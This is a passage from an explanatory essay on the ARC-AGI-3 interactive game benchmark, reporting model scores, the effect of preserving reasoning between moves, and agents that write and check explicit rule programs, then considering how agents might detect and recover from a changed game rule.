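The newest models have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from ARC Prize, the organisation behind François Chollet's puzzles. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but nothing that identifies the objects, the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the player takes on each level with how many people take when they first see the game, so a player who keeps trying something that doesn't work loses points even if it eventually wins.

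When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best verified score on its unpublished games was 0.51%. By July it had reached only 7.78%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone writing that summer could have concluded that language models do not explore. That conclusion lasted about two months. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December scores:

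| Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns fits the earlier point that an agent can notice a shortfall only if it had an expectation. A player that forgets why it made a move can see the result but may no longer know what it was testing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the software kept its reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

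Some successful systems make their expectations explicit. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened, and plan with it. If a move's result differs from the program's prediction, the model learns immediately that the program is wrong, whether or not the move reduces the reward. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this approach scored 99% on the public games. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra developed something similar without such scaffolding, turning the games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

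Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a smaller system that ran offline on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas in short batches of actions and keep plain-text files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agent among the spheres would have needed records like these to work out the order from its penalties. Frieder's system does not change its weights in response to the test games and has no separately trained method of exploring.

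So current models can explore an unfamiliar world, learn from failed actions and change course with fixed weights. ARC-AGI-3 tests this mainly where the player starts without a working method. A change in reward is harder in one respect, because the old method has worked before. An experimenter could test this by letting an agent master a game and then changing one rule without warning. An agent with a predictive program should detect the first unexpected result, as long as it keeps checking its predictions against the results once it starts winning.

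Finding the new rule could be harder. The file of ruled-out hypotheses saves actions as long as the game stays the same, but the change might make one of those hypotheses true. An agent that treats the file as final would then never test the correct one, like the robot that never retested shelf B. To recover, it would have to retest hypotheses that it had correctly ruled out before the change.
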